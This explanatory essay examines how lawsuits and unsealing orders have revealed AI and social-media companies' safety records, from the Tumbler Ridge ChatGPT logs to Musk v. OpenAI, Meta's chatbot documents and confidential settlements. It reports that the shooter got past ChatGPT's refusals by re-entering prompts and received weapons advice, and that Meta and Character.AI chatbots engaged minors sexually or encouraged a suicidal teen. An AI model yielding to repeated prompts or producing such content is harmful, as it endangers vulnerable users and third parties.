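OpenAI's automated system had flagged her account in June 2025, according to one of the complaints (Michigan Public, 2026). She had described scenes of gun violence. Some employees wanted to tell the police, but the company only banned the account. *Mass Murderer’s Chilling ChatGPT Logs Revealed* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered after the shooting. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

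The families of seven people killed or injured in the shooting sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026. On 2 September, people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed thirty more complaints in federal court in San Francisco, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). British Columbia's government sued in October. The victims and families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooting.

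OpenAI asked the court to send the Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits to Canada. It argued that the victims, police, mental-health staff and much of the evidence about what caused the shooting were there, beyond a California court's power to compel, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). OpenAI and Altman also wanted to seal the shooter's chat logs, which the plaintiffs quoted in their amended complaints and in their briefs opposing the move.

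### Judge Corley's order

On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the logs sealed. She called a blanket sealing request "particularly inappropriate" because press coverage had already made many of the messages public. Mother Jones had relied on unnamed sources for its coverage. The judge's reasoning is sensible, since sealing can't restore a secret, but it also means that a leak can influence what a court later unseals.

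OpenAI's first argument for sealing was that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police were still investigating. An investigation can justify sealing, because published evidence might warn a suspect or influence a witness. But the police had not asked for it, and Lee (2026), a lawyer in British Columbia, writes in *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* that they took no position. The province, one of the plaintiffs, opposed sealing. OpenAI is also a poor judge of what the investigation needs, because the investigation might embarrass the company.

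Its second argument, based on British Columbia's privacy law, failed for a similar reason. Corley called it a "vague reference" to rules on how online platforms may use a person's information. She noted that no official or private individual from the province had claimed a privacy interest in more than a month. But a dead user can't claim one, and friends named in the logs may not know about a filing in California, so the lack of claims doesn't prove that nobody's privacy is at stake. Corley partly addressed this by protecting third parties anyway.

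At the time, OpenAI was also in court challenging an order from the province's privacy regulator to hand over documents about the shooting, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). That dispute meant OpenAI was not an obvious advocate for the province's privacy law, though a company can honestly believe both that the law protects a user and that a regulator has asked for too much.

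The third argument relied on the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 US law that stops email providers and similar services from disclosing the contents of users' messages. The Act allows some exceptions, including when the sender or recipient consents. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT or that OpenAI itself could not consent to disclosure, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the most detailed account of the order.

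The point about consent makes sense because an email provider carries messages between other people, while a ChatGPT user writes to OpenAI's own system, so OpenAI may count as the recipient. But Corley found only that OpenAI had not proved its case. She did not hold that the Act can never cover a chatbot, and another company could make a better argument. Her order also doesn't bind other judges.

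She allowed two kinds of redaction. One covers "tactical advice and operational guidance" for making explosives or other weapons. The other covers references to third parties, whom the plaintiffs described as living people. She identified one such name in the complaint by British Columbia's public bodies.

Corley refused a redaction that the plaintiffs had proposed for "potential minor sexual content". She reasoned that the cases are largely about how ChatGPT responded to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems, including when she allegedly asked for violent sexual fantasies. Sealing those exchanges would have hidden some of that conduct. This is the hardest part of the order to accept, since a 17-year-old's sexual messages would be private in almost any other setting. Publishing ChatGPT's replies in full and summarising the user's prompts might have protected more of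 her privacy.

Corley ordered the plaintiffs to file the complaints and briefs publicly on 8 December. The Canadian Press reports that only the conversations about weapons and explosives stayed closed, while the parties worked on a narrow proposal to seal them. But according to Bot Mutiny, the complete logs, an exhibit to the provincial complaint, also stayed closed for the time being. The parties had seven days to discuss them and 14 to file a single request covering whatever they still wanted sealed. Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, had asked to intervene to open the records, but Corley denied the request as moot.

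The release went ahead on 8 December. An unredacted version of OpenAI's request to dismiss the lawsuits had also become public the day before, weeks after the company filed it, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese news report. In the filing, OpenAI accused the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. It said ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times.

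The complete logs matter to both sides because nobody can tell from passages picked by either side how often ChatGPT answered a prompt it had first refused. Harrison Dupré describes a Wall Street Journal review of the chats, which found that Van Rootselaar often got past a refusal by entering the same prompt again. If that worked after half of the 1,800 refusals, ChatGPT would have answered about 900 prompts it had first refused. If it worked after 1 in 50, the figure would be 36, and OpenAI's defence would look much better.

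### Applying the order to another document

Corley's reasoning suggests some questions that a reader can ask about any AI record that a company wants sealed:

1. Has the person or agency that secrecy would protect asked for it, or is the company speaking for them?
2. Does the law that the company cites cover this kind of record, and has the company shown that it does?
3. Is the information already public?
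4. Is the passage part of what the lawsuit is about? If so, it should stay open even if it is unpleasant to read.
5. Would removing a name, a number or a set of instructions prevent the harm?

Suppose a plaintiff files an AI company's incident ticket in court. In the ticket, a reviewer reports that a user asked how to poison his sister. The reviewer names the sister, copies the chatbot's answer and records the score from the company's filter. A manager has replied that the matter is "not worth a call to the police". The company asks the court to seal the whole ticket, citing a police investigation and the user's privacy.

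If the police have not asked for secrecy, the investigation is a weak reason for sealing. The judge should redact the sister's name even if she has not asked, because she may not know that the ticket exists. The judge should also redact the poison and the dose, but not the fact that the chatbot supplied that information. The filter score raises the trade-secret and safeguard questions that Corley did not have to decide, and the judge could seal it until the company changes the filter. The manager's reply should stay unredacted, because a lawsuit over the poisoning would depend largely on what the company did once it knew.

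## What trials and unsealed filings have revealed about AI systems

Arguments over redaction matter less once a case reaches trial, because lawyers have to persuade the jury with evidence the public can hear. In 2026 OpenAI went through one such trial and Meta went through several. Some of the evidence concerned AI models, and the rest concerned social media, whose effects on children Meta had studied for years.

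### How an exhibit becomes public

Before a trial, each side lists the exhibits it may use and objects to the other side's. The judge can exclude a document because it is irrelevant, or because it would prejudice the jurors much more than inform them. An excluded safety report usually stays as secret as it was. If the judge allows the report, a lawyer shows it to a witness who can confirm what it is, asks the judge to admit it as evidence, and questions the witness about it. Reporters in the courtroom can then describe it and usually get a copy.

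Many witnesses appear at trial only on video. Lawyers question them during discovery, for up to seven hours under the normal federal limit, and later play excerpts for the jury. The rest of the recording can stay confidential.

A judge can still restrict what the public sees at trial. Jurors might read an exhibit on screens that face away from the public seats, or the judge might briefly clear the courtroom while an engineer explains a trade secret. But clearing the courtroom requires a strong reason, and a company would struggle to give one for an internal warning that jurors will use to reach their verdict.

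The rules of evidence also affect which documents the public sees. A plaintiff can generally use an employee's work emails against the company. The company usually can't use its own employees' reassuring emails to prove that its product was safe, unless they fit an exception such as the one for routine business records. It has to call the employees to testify instead. The public therefore tends to see the alarming evidence in documents written at the time, and the company's response in testimony from witnesses who know they are defending it.

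### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and invested $38 million in its first years. He accused its chief executive, Sam Altman, of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The trial took place in federal court in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Musk also claimed that OpenAI had abandoned its safety commitments for profit, which made its safety procedures somewhat relevant. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers warned the lawyers not to turn the case into a debate about AI safety, but the subject kept coming up, as The Business Standard's *AI safety concerns overshadow Musk-OpenAI courtroom battle* reports.

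The most useful safety evidence concerned the Deployment Safety Board, an internal panel that reviews models before release. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified that Microsoft had put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in India before the board evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Campbell did not think this model posed a huge risk, but she worried about the precedent, since people who skip a review for a fairly safe model may skip it again for a dangerous one.

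In a video deposition, Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, said Altman had falsely told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). The New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. Murati's testimony is evidence of what Altman told her, but whether the board reviewed the model anyway and whether the model was dangerous are separate questions.

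The New York Times had already reported the Indian launch in June 2024, and The Wall Street Journal had published the GPT-4 Turbo story in March 2025. But Campbell and Murati gave their accounts under oath, and lawyers could challenge what they said, conditions that newspaper sources rarely face.

Other witnesses spoke about oversight of Altman himself. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who fired him in November 2023, described that decision, and Ilya Sutskever, another of the directors, said he had been thinking about concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year beforehand (Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). This testimony bears on whether the board could supervise its chief executive, but it offers little evidence about how safe any model was. One of the best-known exhibits, a text exchange that inspired many memes,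 offers even less. While he was out of the job, Altman texted Murati asking whether things were moving "directionally good or bad", and she answered, "Sam this is very bad", Fortune (2026) reports.

Musk's lawyers wanted to make OpenAI look careless, while OpenAI's lawyers wanted to show that Musk's own AI company, xAI, was no better. Musk lost a fight to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers later got Campbell to agree that OpenAI's approach to safety was superior to xAI's, though she called this a "speculative opinion". But during the first week, Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) noted that nobody had yet mentioned the racist posts and explicit images of children that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had produced. The testimony up to then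 therefore gave a misleading picture of which company had the worse safety record.

OpenAI's witnesses disputed that it had abandoned its safety commitments. One of them, its "chief futurist" Joshua Achiam, testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" at a company-wide meeting for questioning Musk's commitment to AI safety (Miller (2026), in *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting*).

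On 18 May, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. Fortune reports that the jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. They also did not decide whether Microsoft had aided the alleged breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Nobody asked them whether OpenAI tests its models properly. The trial therefore neither proved Murati's accusation against Altman nor cleared him of it.

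It is harder to say what stayed sealed. A trial makes public the exhibits the judge admits and the testimony the lawyers present, but not the rest of the discovery files. The public can also learn that someone skipped a review without learning what the review would have found. To find that out, a reader would need the safety board's minutes, test results and risk assessments.

### Meta's messages about chatbots and minors

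New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta began in 2023 as a case about addictive feeds and child predators, so the state had to fight for records about chatbots. Meta told the court in October 2025 that producing them was "entirely infeasible" with four months left before trial. The state won at a hearing on 7 November, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025). Eighty days later, the state filed the staff messages about AI companions and minors.

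In the messages, as Reuters describes them, senior Meta staff raised concerns about the company's chatbots. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to offer adults romantic chatbot characters who were under 18. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block such characters because they sexualised minors. Nick Clegg, who was head of global policy until early 2025, worried that teenagers might use the companions mainly for sexual conversations.

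The state alleged that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had rejected its safety staff's recommendations. The documents cited in the filing support this only in part, and Zuckerberg wrote none of them. According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February 2024, he wanted the rules to be "less restrictive than proposed". But in another message that month, an employee relayed his view that the AI companions should not have sexually explicit conversations with at least the younger teenagers, and that adults should not have under-18 characters as romantic companions.

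The evidence on parental controls is more indirect. In March 2024 an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for controls that would let parents turn the chatbots off, but that the leaders of the AI group had refused, "stating Mark decision". The employee was relaying what managers had said about Zuckerberg's decision. The account may well be accurate, but a lawyer would want to question the managers.

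Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the state of "cherry-picking" and pointed to the limits Zuckerberg had supported. But Meta has the rest of the messages and could release any that support Stone's accusation, since a protective order does not normally stop a company from publishing its own documents.

The public already knew how the chatbots behaved. In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal found that they engaged in sexual role-play with users of all ages, and in August Reuters reported that Meta's guidelines allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta said that the guidelines had been an error and that it was changing its policies. A summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Chatbots Allowed Harmful Interactions with Children and Spread Misinformation* (2025) says that Meta's legal and ethics teams had approved the guidelines. The court filing added evidence, with names and dates,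 that senior safety staff had objected to parts of the plan.

Meta removed teenagers' access to its AI companions about a week before the filing, pending a new version. The trial was less than a month away and Meta knew what evidence the state had, so the lawsuit may have influenced the decision. The earlier press reports and the reaction in Congress could also explain it.

### A test that Meta's chatbots failed

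The state also used some of Meta's test results. Its expert witness, Damon McCoy of New York University, cited internal tests in which the chatbots violated Meta's content policies up to 67% of the time, according to NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. The 67% figure was the worst result, and Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) reports that the tests were of a product Meta had not released.

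Testers also usually write prompts meant to make a chatbot fail. Suppose the product had been released, 1 in 1,000 real conversations contained such a prompt, and the chatbot failed on 67% of them. Only about 0.07% of conversations would break the rules, but with 10 million conversations a day, that would be 6,700 daily.

A careful company should test its products and hold back any it finds unsafe, so the result would count heavily against Meta only if it had ignored the failures or released something similar. The public can debate what this test means because a lawyer brought it to court.

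### What the New Mexico court decided

On 24 March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misrepresenting the safety of Facebook and Instagram to young users. The jurors found that the company had concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms, according to AP's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). Besides internal documents, they had evidence from decoy accounts that the state's investigators had set up to pose as children of 14 and younger, Bloomberg Government reports.

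The verdict concerned what Meta had told the public about its platforms, so it did not settle what Zuckerberg had decided about chatbots. In the second phase, which had no jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on 6 August that Meta had created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million, according to *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026). He also issued a five-year decree requiring Meta to prevent children in the state from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots.

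Biedscheid refused some of the other changes the state wanted, such as limits on infinite scroll, partly because they might infringe Meta's freedom of speech. Meta said it would appeal and that the state's claims "misrepresent the facts".

### Internal research in the social media cases

Lawsuits over social media have disclosed more internal research than those over chatbots, though often years after it was done. When a group of states sued Meta in October 2023, they had to redact much of their complaint, and newspapers revealed the hidden passages a month later (JURIST's *NYT and WSJ* (2023)). Passages first redacted in New Mexico's complaint became public in January 2024. They quoted messages and presentations from 2020 and 2021 in which Meta's staff discussed how adult strangers could contact children on Instagram (Fortune (2024)).

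A 2020 Meta study called Project Mercury came to light in November 2025, when Reuters reported on a filing by school districts suing Meta and other platforms. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The districts alleged that Meta had buried the findings. Meta said it had stopped the study because the method was flawed. That objection could have some merit, since participants knew they had given up Facebook and might have expected to feel better, but a company can address such a flaw by running a better study.

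In early 2026 a jury in Los Angeles heard the case of a 20-year-old woman, identified as K.G.M., who said she had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. Her lawyers showed the jurors internal documents in which Zuckerberg and other executives described efforts to attract and keep children and teenagers, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). The jurors also heard about Project MYST, a survey Meta ran with the University of Chicago. It found that parental supervision made little difference to whether teenagers could control their use of social media.

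On 25 March the jury awarded $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages, with the punitive portion split into $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube (Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026)). The jurors found that the companies had failed to warn K.G.M. of the risks. The verdict covers one person's injuries, so it can't establish how often the platforms harm other people. Meta said it disagreed with the verdict, and Google, which owns YouTube, said it would appeal, according to Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial*.

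The states' own trial began in Oakland in August, again before Gonzalez Rogers. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company had consistently put profit ahead of safety. He had told Congress much the same in 2023. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, began defending Meta's record on 25 August. The next day the states announced a $17 billion settlement, which ended the trial before Zuckerberg could testify (Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Meta agreed to cap children's daily use, stop push notifications during school hours and check users' ages more reliably.

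Judge Gonzalez Rogers quickly approved the deal but raised concerns about how Meta was handling attorney-client privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. A company can keep research out of discovery by wrongly labeling it as legal advice.

Documents kept emerging after the settlement, which covered only the states' claims. In October 2026, newly unredacted records showed that Meta had rejected internal efforts to study social media's effects on teenagers' health. Meta had also set a goal to "get the academic community to disavow" Jonathan Haidt, a professor who links social media to worsening mental health (Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*), though the goal alone does not prove that anyone acted on it.

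The rejected studies suggest a drawback of disclosure, which is that a company may decide to do less research after lawyers read its studies to a jury. Plaintiffs can discourage this by arguing that a company with hundreds of millions of young users was negligent not to do the research, but it is much harder to show a jury a missing study than an alarming one.

### The disclosures compared

The table lists the main AI disclosures from the Musk and New Mexico cases, as well as the Tumbler Ridge logs and the Tesla crash data. The last row, on Meta's Project Mercury, is about social media rather than AI and is included for comparison.

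| Disclosure | Was it new? | What released it | How long after the company knew | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta staff's objections to romantic chatbots | Partly; the press had exposed the chatbots' behaviour in 2025 | A court filing, January 2026 | About 2 years | A judge restricted the chatbots in New Mexico; Meta said it would appeal |
| Failed tests of Meta's chatbots | Apparently | An expert witness, February 2026 | Unclear | Nothing clearly due to the tests |
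| GPT-4's launch in India before a safety review | No; the press reported it in 2024 | Trial testimony, May 2026 | About 3½ years | The court ordered nothing, because Musk lost |
| Altman's alleged false statement about a review | No, but Murati's sworn account was | A video deposition played at trial, May 2026 | About 2½ years | The court ordered nothing |
| The Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats | Partly; the press had obtained some | An unsealing order, December 2026 | About 18 months after OpenAI banned her account | Too early to tell |
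| Tesla's Autopilot crash data | Yes | An expert's search of the car's computer, then a trial in 2025 | About 6 years | A jury awarded about $243 million against Tesla |
| Meta's Project Mercury | Yes | A court filing, November 2025 | About 5 years | Meta settled with the states, who had much other evidence |

Reporters had already published at least part of four of the six AI disclosures. In those cases, the courts mostly added names, dates and sworn accounts, which are more useful for deciding who was responsible than for warning users. The delays are also long compared with how long a model stays in use. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4 from ChatGPT by the time jurors heard about the model's launch in India, so the testimony was useful mainly as evidence of how the company makes decisions.

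### Tests for catastrophic risks

None of these disclosures is a test of whether one of the most capable AI models could help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a major cyberattack or escape human control. Some lawsuit may have released such a test, since lawyers file thousands of exhibits that no reporter describes. But the well-known cases have not given the public a way to check what AI companies say about these risks in the evaluations they choose to publish.

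The most likely reason is that people sue over injuries that have already happened, and discovery covers only what is relevant to their claims. Parents whose son died after talking to a chatbot about suicide don't need its bioweapon test results to prove their case. The Tumbler Ridge logs include advice about weapons, but they record only what ChatGPT told one user, so they can't establish the most dangerous thing it could do. Musk's lawsuit came closer to the subject, but it was about an alleged broken promise, and the judge tried to limit the case to that issue.

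Some other lawsuits could make such tests relevant before a catastrophe. Shareholders might accuse a company of misleading them about a model's dangers, or an employee might claim that managers fired her for reporting a failed test. As with the Tumbler Ridge chats, a judge could seal any weapon instructions but leave public the date of the test, whether the model passed, and who approved its release.

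## Confidential settlements

Snap and TikTok were defendants in the first social media trial until January 2026, when each settled with K.G.M., the young woman who brought the case. The Los Angeles jury therefore never ruled on her claims against them. In a settlement, a plaintiff gives up a claim, usually for money. If the settlement is confidential, the plaintiff also agrees to stay silent.

### What the parties promise

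Suppose a family sues an AI company over a son's death, and its lawyers read the company's internal warnings during discovery. The company then offers to settle. The agreement could include any of these terms:

| Term | What the family promises | Effect on safety evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Secret amount | Not to say what the company paid | Small, though later families can't tell what a similar claim is worth |
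| Secret facts | Not to discuss the case or what they learned from it | Silences some of the people who know the evidence best |
| Non-disparagement | Not to criticise the company, even truthfully | Can stop a parent from warning others, even using public facts |
| Return of documents | To send back or destroy the company's records | May leave the company with the only copies |
| Penalty | To pay or give up a fixed sum for a breach | Makes the family cautious even about what they are allowed to say |

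A family that agrees to keep only the settlement amount secret can still talk about what the chatbot told their son. But the protective order from discovery normally outlasts the case, so they can't publish documents the company marked confidential.

A person who breaks a confidentiality agreement can lose the settlement money. Patrick Snay, a former headmaster, settled an age-discrimination claim against a private school in Miami and told his daughter. She wrote on Facebook that the school was paying for her holiday in Europe. In 2014 a Florida appeals court held that Snay had broken the agreement, and he lost the $80,000 the school had promised him.

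Most agreements have exceptions, which usually let the plaintiff talk to a spouse, tax adviser or insurer, obey a subpoena, and answer a government agency's questions. A plaintiff who "may communicate with any government agency" can report a hazard without being asked, but one who "may respond to a subpoena" has to wait for one, and an agency won't send a subpoena about a hazard it doesn't know about. Some agreements also require the plaintiff to notify the company before answering a subpoena, which gives the company time to object. Even an agreement with no exceptions doesn't excuse a witness from obeying a valid subpoena, and a few states limit agreements that hide a public hazard.

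Under the American Bar Association's model ethics rules, which most states follow in some form, a settlement can't restrict a lawyer's right to represent other clients. The association's ethics committee has concluded that a lawyer may promise not to reveal information from a case, but may not promise never to use it against the same company. A lawyer who has seen an AI company's test results in one family's case may be unable to quote them to the next family, but she knows which records to request.

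### Private contracts and court records

Most settlements never enter the court file. The parties sign a contract and file a short notice ending the case, usually without a judge reviewing the terms. *Settlement records*, part of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's guide to open courts, quotes an appeals court as saying that such an agreement has "the identical status as any other private contract".

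If the parties file the agreement and a judge approves or enforces it, the public usually has a presumptive right to see it. In one case, a newspaper got a copy of a sealed settlement because a federal judge had approved it, and the appeals court thought the public should know what terms a judge would accept. In California, a party that wants to seal a filed settlement must show that disclosure would cause serious injury.

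Keeping the agreement out of court makes it harder to enforce. If a mother who settled breaks her promise of silence, the company may have to sue her, and it will probably need to show a judge the agreement. In 2025 the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania held that the public's normal right of access applies to papers filed in disputes over enforcing a settlement, and that the parties can't give up the public's right to ask for them.

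A settlement doesn't seal court records that are already public. In 2023 the parties to a settled case in Illinois asked a federal judge to seal the entire file and replace the plaintiff's name with a pseudonym. The judge refused, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

### The Character.AI and Google settlements

Character.AI is an app for chatting with fictional characters. Two former Google engineers founded it in 2021, and Google rehired them in 2024 in a $2.7 billion deal that also licensed some of the company's technology. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. He had died that February after forming a close attachment to the app's chatbots.

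On 7 January 2026 the parties told the federal court in Florida that they had settled. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The parents in these cases had accused the companies of knowingly exposing minors to an unsafe product (MLex, *Google, Character.AI settle wrongful death lawsuits filed by parents*, 2026).

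None of the cases had reached trial. In Florida, Character.AI had argued that the First Amendment protected it, but the judge allowed much of Garcia's lawsuit to proceed in May 2025, according to a timeline by Tech Policy Press. In Texas, a dispute over whether one child's claims belonged in private arbitration had kept them on hold until a judge let them resume in October 2025 (Mealey's, *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family’s Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025)). The Colorado and New York families had sued in September 2025, less than four months before the settlement (Law360, *E.S. et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*). The parties told the Texas court that they expected the deal to also resolve similar cases (Mealey's, *Parties Seek Stay After Possible Settlement Of AI Chatbot Suit* (2026)).

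The public already knew a good deal about Sewell's conversations. AP (2026) reported that screenshots showed the chatbot urging him in his final moments to "come home to me as soon as possible". Four months before the settlement, Garcia (2025) testified to the US Senate that chatbots had manipulated and "sexually groomed" him. Lawyers had also argued that Google was responsible, claiming that Character.AI's founders developed the underlying technology at Google and left after it refused to release their chatbot, according to *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026).

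The January court filings included no admission of liability and did not disclose the settlement terms, such as how much the companies would pay, whether they had promised to change anything, or what the families could still say. The filings also did not reveal how Character.AI had tested its chatbots for use by children, how often other children had similar conversations, or what Google knew about the risks when it licensed the technology. At a trial, lawyers could have questioned the founders under oath about those last three questions.

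Character.AI had already announced in October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats, so the missing evidence was less urgent for its own young users. But other companies offer similar chatbots, and their engineers and customers could have learned from that evidence.

Nearly a week after the settlement became public, Character.AI and the Social Media Victims Law Center, which represented the plaintiffs, issued a joint statement. They said the families would "continue their education and advocacy efforts", so the agreement apparently left them some freedom to campaign. They also praised Character.AI for "innovative and decisive steps" on safety. The company may have bargained for that praise, but the lawyers may also have sincerely welcomed the new limits on teenagers.

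A dispute over legal fees could have revealed more. In February an Orlando law firm asked for a share of the settlement and complained that nobody had told it about the deal, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. The court ordered the firm to file its proof under seal. On 11 June the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2026) rejected the claim because the firm's documents did not support it, in an order that did not state the settlement amount.

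A private settlement doesn't bind a government that hasn't signed it. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) sued Character.AI and its founders on 8 January, the day after the Florida notice. If that case goes ahead, the state can request many of the same records in discovery.

### Settlements that need a judge's approval

AP reported that judges still had to approve the Character.AI settlements. The Florida court had already dismissed Garcia's case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or ask to reopen the lawsuit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The court extended that deadline in April and did not report approving any terms in its June order.

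Courts review many children's settlements because a child can't sign away a claim alone, and a parent or lawyer might accept too little. *Order Granting Petition to Approve Settlement and Compromise of Minor's Claim* (2026), from an unrelated case in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, cites a "special duty" to protect children who sue. Judges in that region compare the child's share with the amounts in similar cases to decide whether it is fair, which is harder when those amounts are secret. This duty applies most clearly to the living children in the other Character.AI cases. Sewell's parents sued on behalf of his estate, and state law determines when a judge must approve that kind of settlement.

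The approval process can make the amount public. In 2023 an injured child agreed to settle a case against the toymaker Fisher-Price on condition that the amount stayed secret. The judge refused to seal it, according to Virginia Rocket Docket Blog's *EDVA Judge Denies Motion to Seal Parties’ Settlement* (2023). The lawyers had warned that swindlers might target the child, but the court papers used only the child's initials and the money was going into a trust. In 2025 a judge in Maine also unsealed a schoolgirl's settlement, although nobody had opposed keeping it secret (US District Court for the District of Maine's *Order on Defendants’ Unopposed Motion to Seal*).

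Lawyers still try to keep settlement amounts secret. In December 2026, lawyers for a 16-year-old girl known as S.J. asked a judge to approve settlements with Meta, Google and other social media companies, but blacked out the amounts in their court papers (*Plaintiffs Settle with Snap 3 Days After Accord Announced with Meta* (2026)).

Settlement papers may contain little about a hazard even if a judge makes them public. The judge reviews the settlement to protect the child who sued, so the papers mostly describe the injuries and the money. The judge doesn't need to read the company's safety tests to decide whether the payment is fair, and doesn't normally ask whether other children remain in danger.

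### Settling just before a trial

Snap settled confidentially with K.G.M. on 20 January 2026. TikTok agreed to settle a week later, hours before jury selection began (Bloomberg Government's *TikTok Joins Snap Settling Youth Addiction Suit Before Trial* (2026)). Law professor Eric Goldman said it was hard to infer much from either deal. "We don't know if any money moved," he said, and the companies might have been avoiding a particularly sympathetic plaintiff.

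The trial went ahead against Meta and YouTube, but both companies settled in the case planned for a second Los Angeles trial later in the year. YouTube settled in June with a boy who said the platform had damaged his mental health (Claims Journal's *Google's YouTube Settles Case Over Social Media Harm to Children* (2026)). Meta settled on 30 October, during jury selection, leaving Snap as the only defendant, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*.

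Snap settled the following Monday, two days before opening statements (Kitson (2026), in *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta*). The settlement ended the trial, so the public did not hear the testimony that Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, was due to give (Bell (2026), in *Snap settles social media addiction lawsuit to avoid trial*).

Snap has now settled two cases before a jury could decide them. This doesn't prove it was hiding something, because any company might pay to avoid a loss like the one Meta and YouTube had already suffered against K.G.M. But the public has heard much less at trial about Snap's internal research than about Meta's.

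Meta's August settlement with the states was more open. Its main terms were public, and a federal judge questioned the lawyers about them at a hearing, Law360 reported. But the settlement also spared Mark Zuckerberg from testifying, so a settlement with public terms can still keep evidence out of court.

### The settlement OpenAI could not see

Sometimes even another party to the lawsuit can't see a settlement. In September 2026, Musk's companies X and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) resolved their iPhone claims against Apple but kept pursuing OpenAI (Katz (2026), in *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*).

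OpenAI filed an emergency motion to see the deal, arguing that its terms might undermine the remaining claims (Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*). That was at least plausible, because if Apple had agreed to build Grok into the iPhone, for example, OpenAI could have argued that its own deal with Apple had not shut Grok out.

The judge first ordered SpaceXAI and Apple to give him a copy of their antitrust settlement to read privately (Law360's *SpaceXAI, Apple Must Show Texas Judge Antitrust Deal Terms*). He then ruled that OpenAI could not see the settlement because it was not relevant to the case against OpenAI (Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*).

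OpenAI lost on the question of relevance. The parties' promise of secrecy would not by itself have protected the agreement from discovery. A family suing an AI company could face the same relevance objection if it asked for the company's settlements with other families. The family would probably do better to ask for the incident reports behind those settlements, which bear more directly on whether the company knew of the danger.

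### What silence is worth

A company may pay extra for secrecy if it expects publicity to bring more lawsuits. Suppose a plaintiff has a claim worth $2 million and has found a damaging safety test. If she discloses it, there is a 10% chance that 50 more people will bring successful claims for $1 million each. The expected cost of disclosure to the company is 0.10 × 50 × $1 million, or $5 million, so it should be willing to pay up to $5 million for her silence on top of the $2 million for her claim.

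Suppose the plaintiff would rather warn people but would stay silent for $500,000. Any payment for silence between $500,000 and $5 million makes both sides better off. If they agree on the midpoint, $2.75 million, she receives $4.75 million in total.

| | If she can speak | If she sells her silence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
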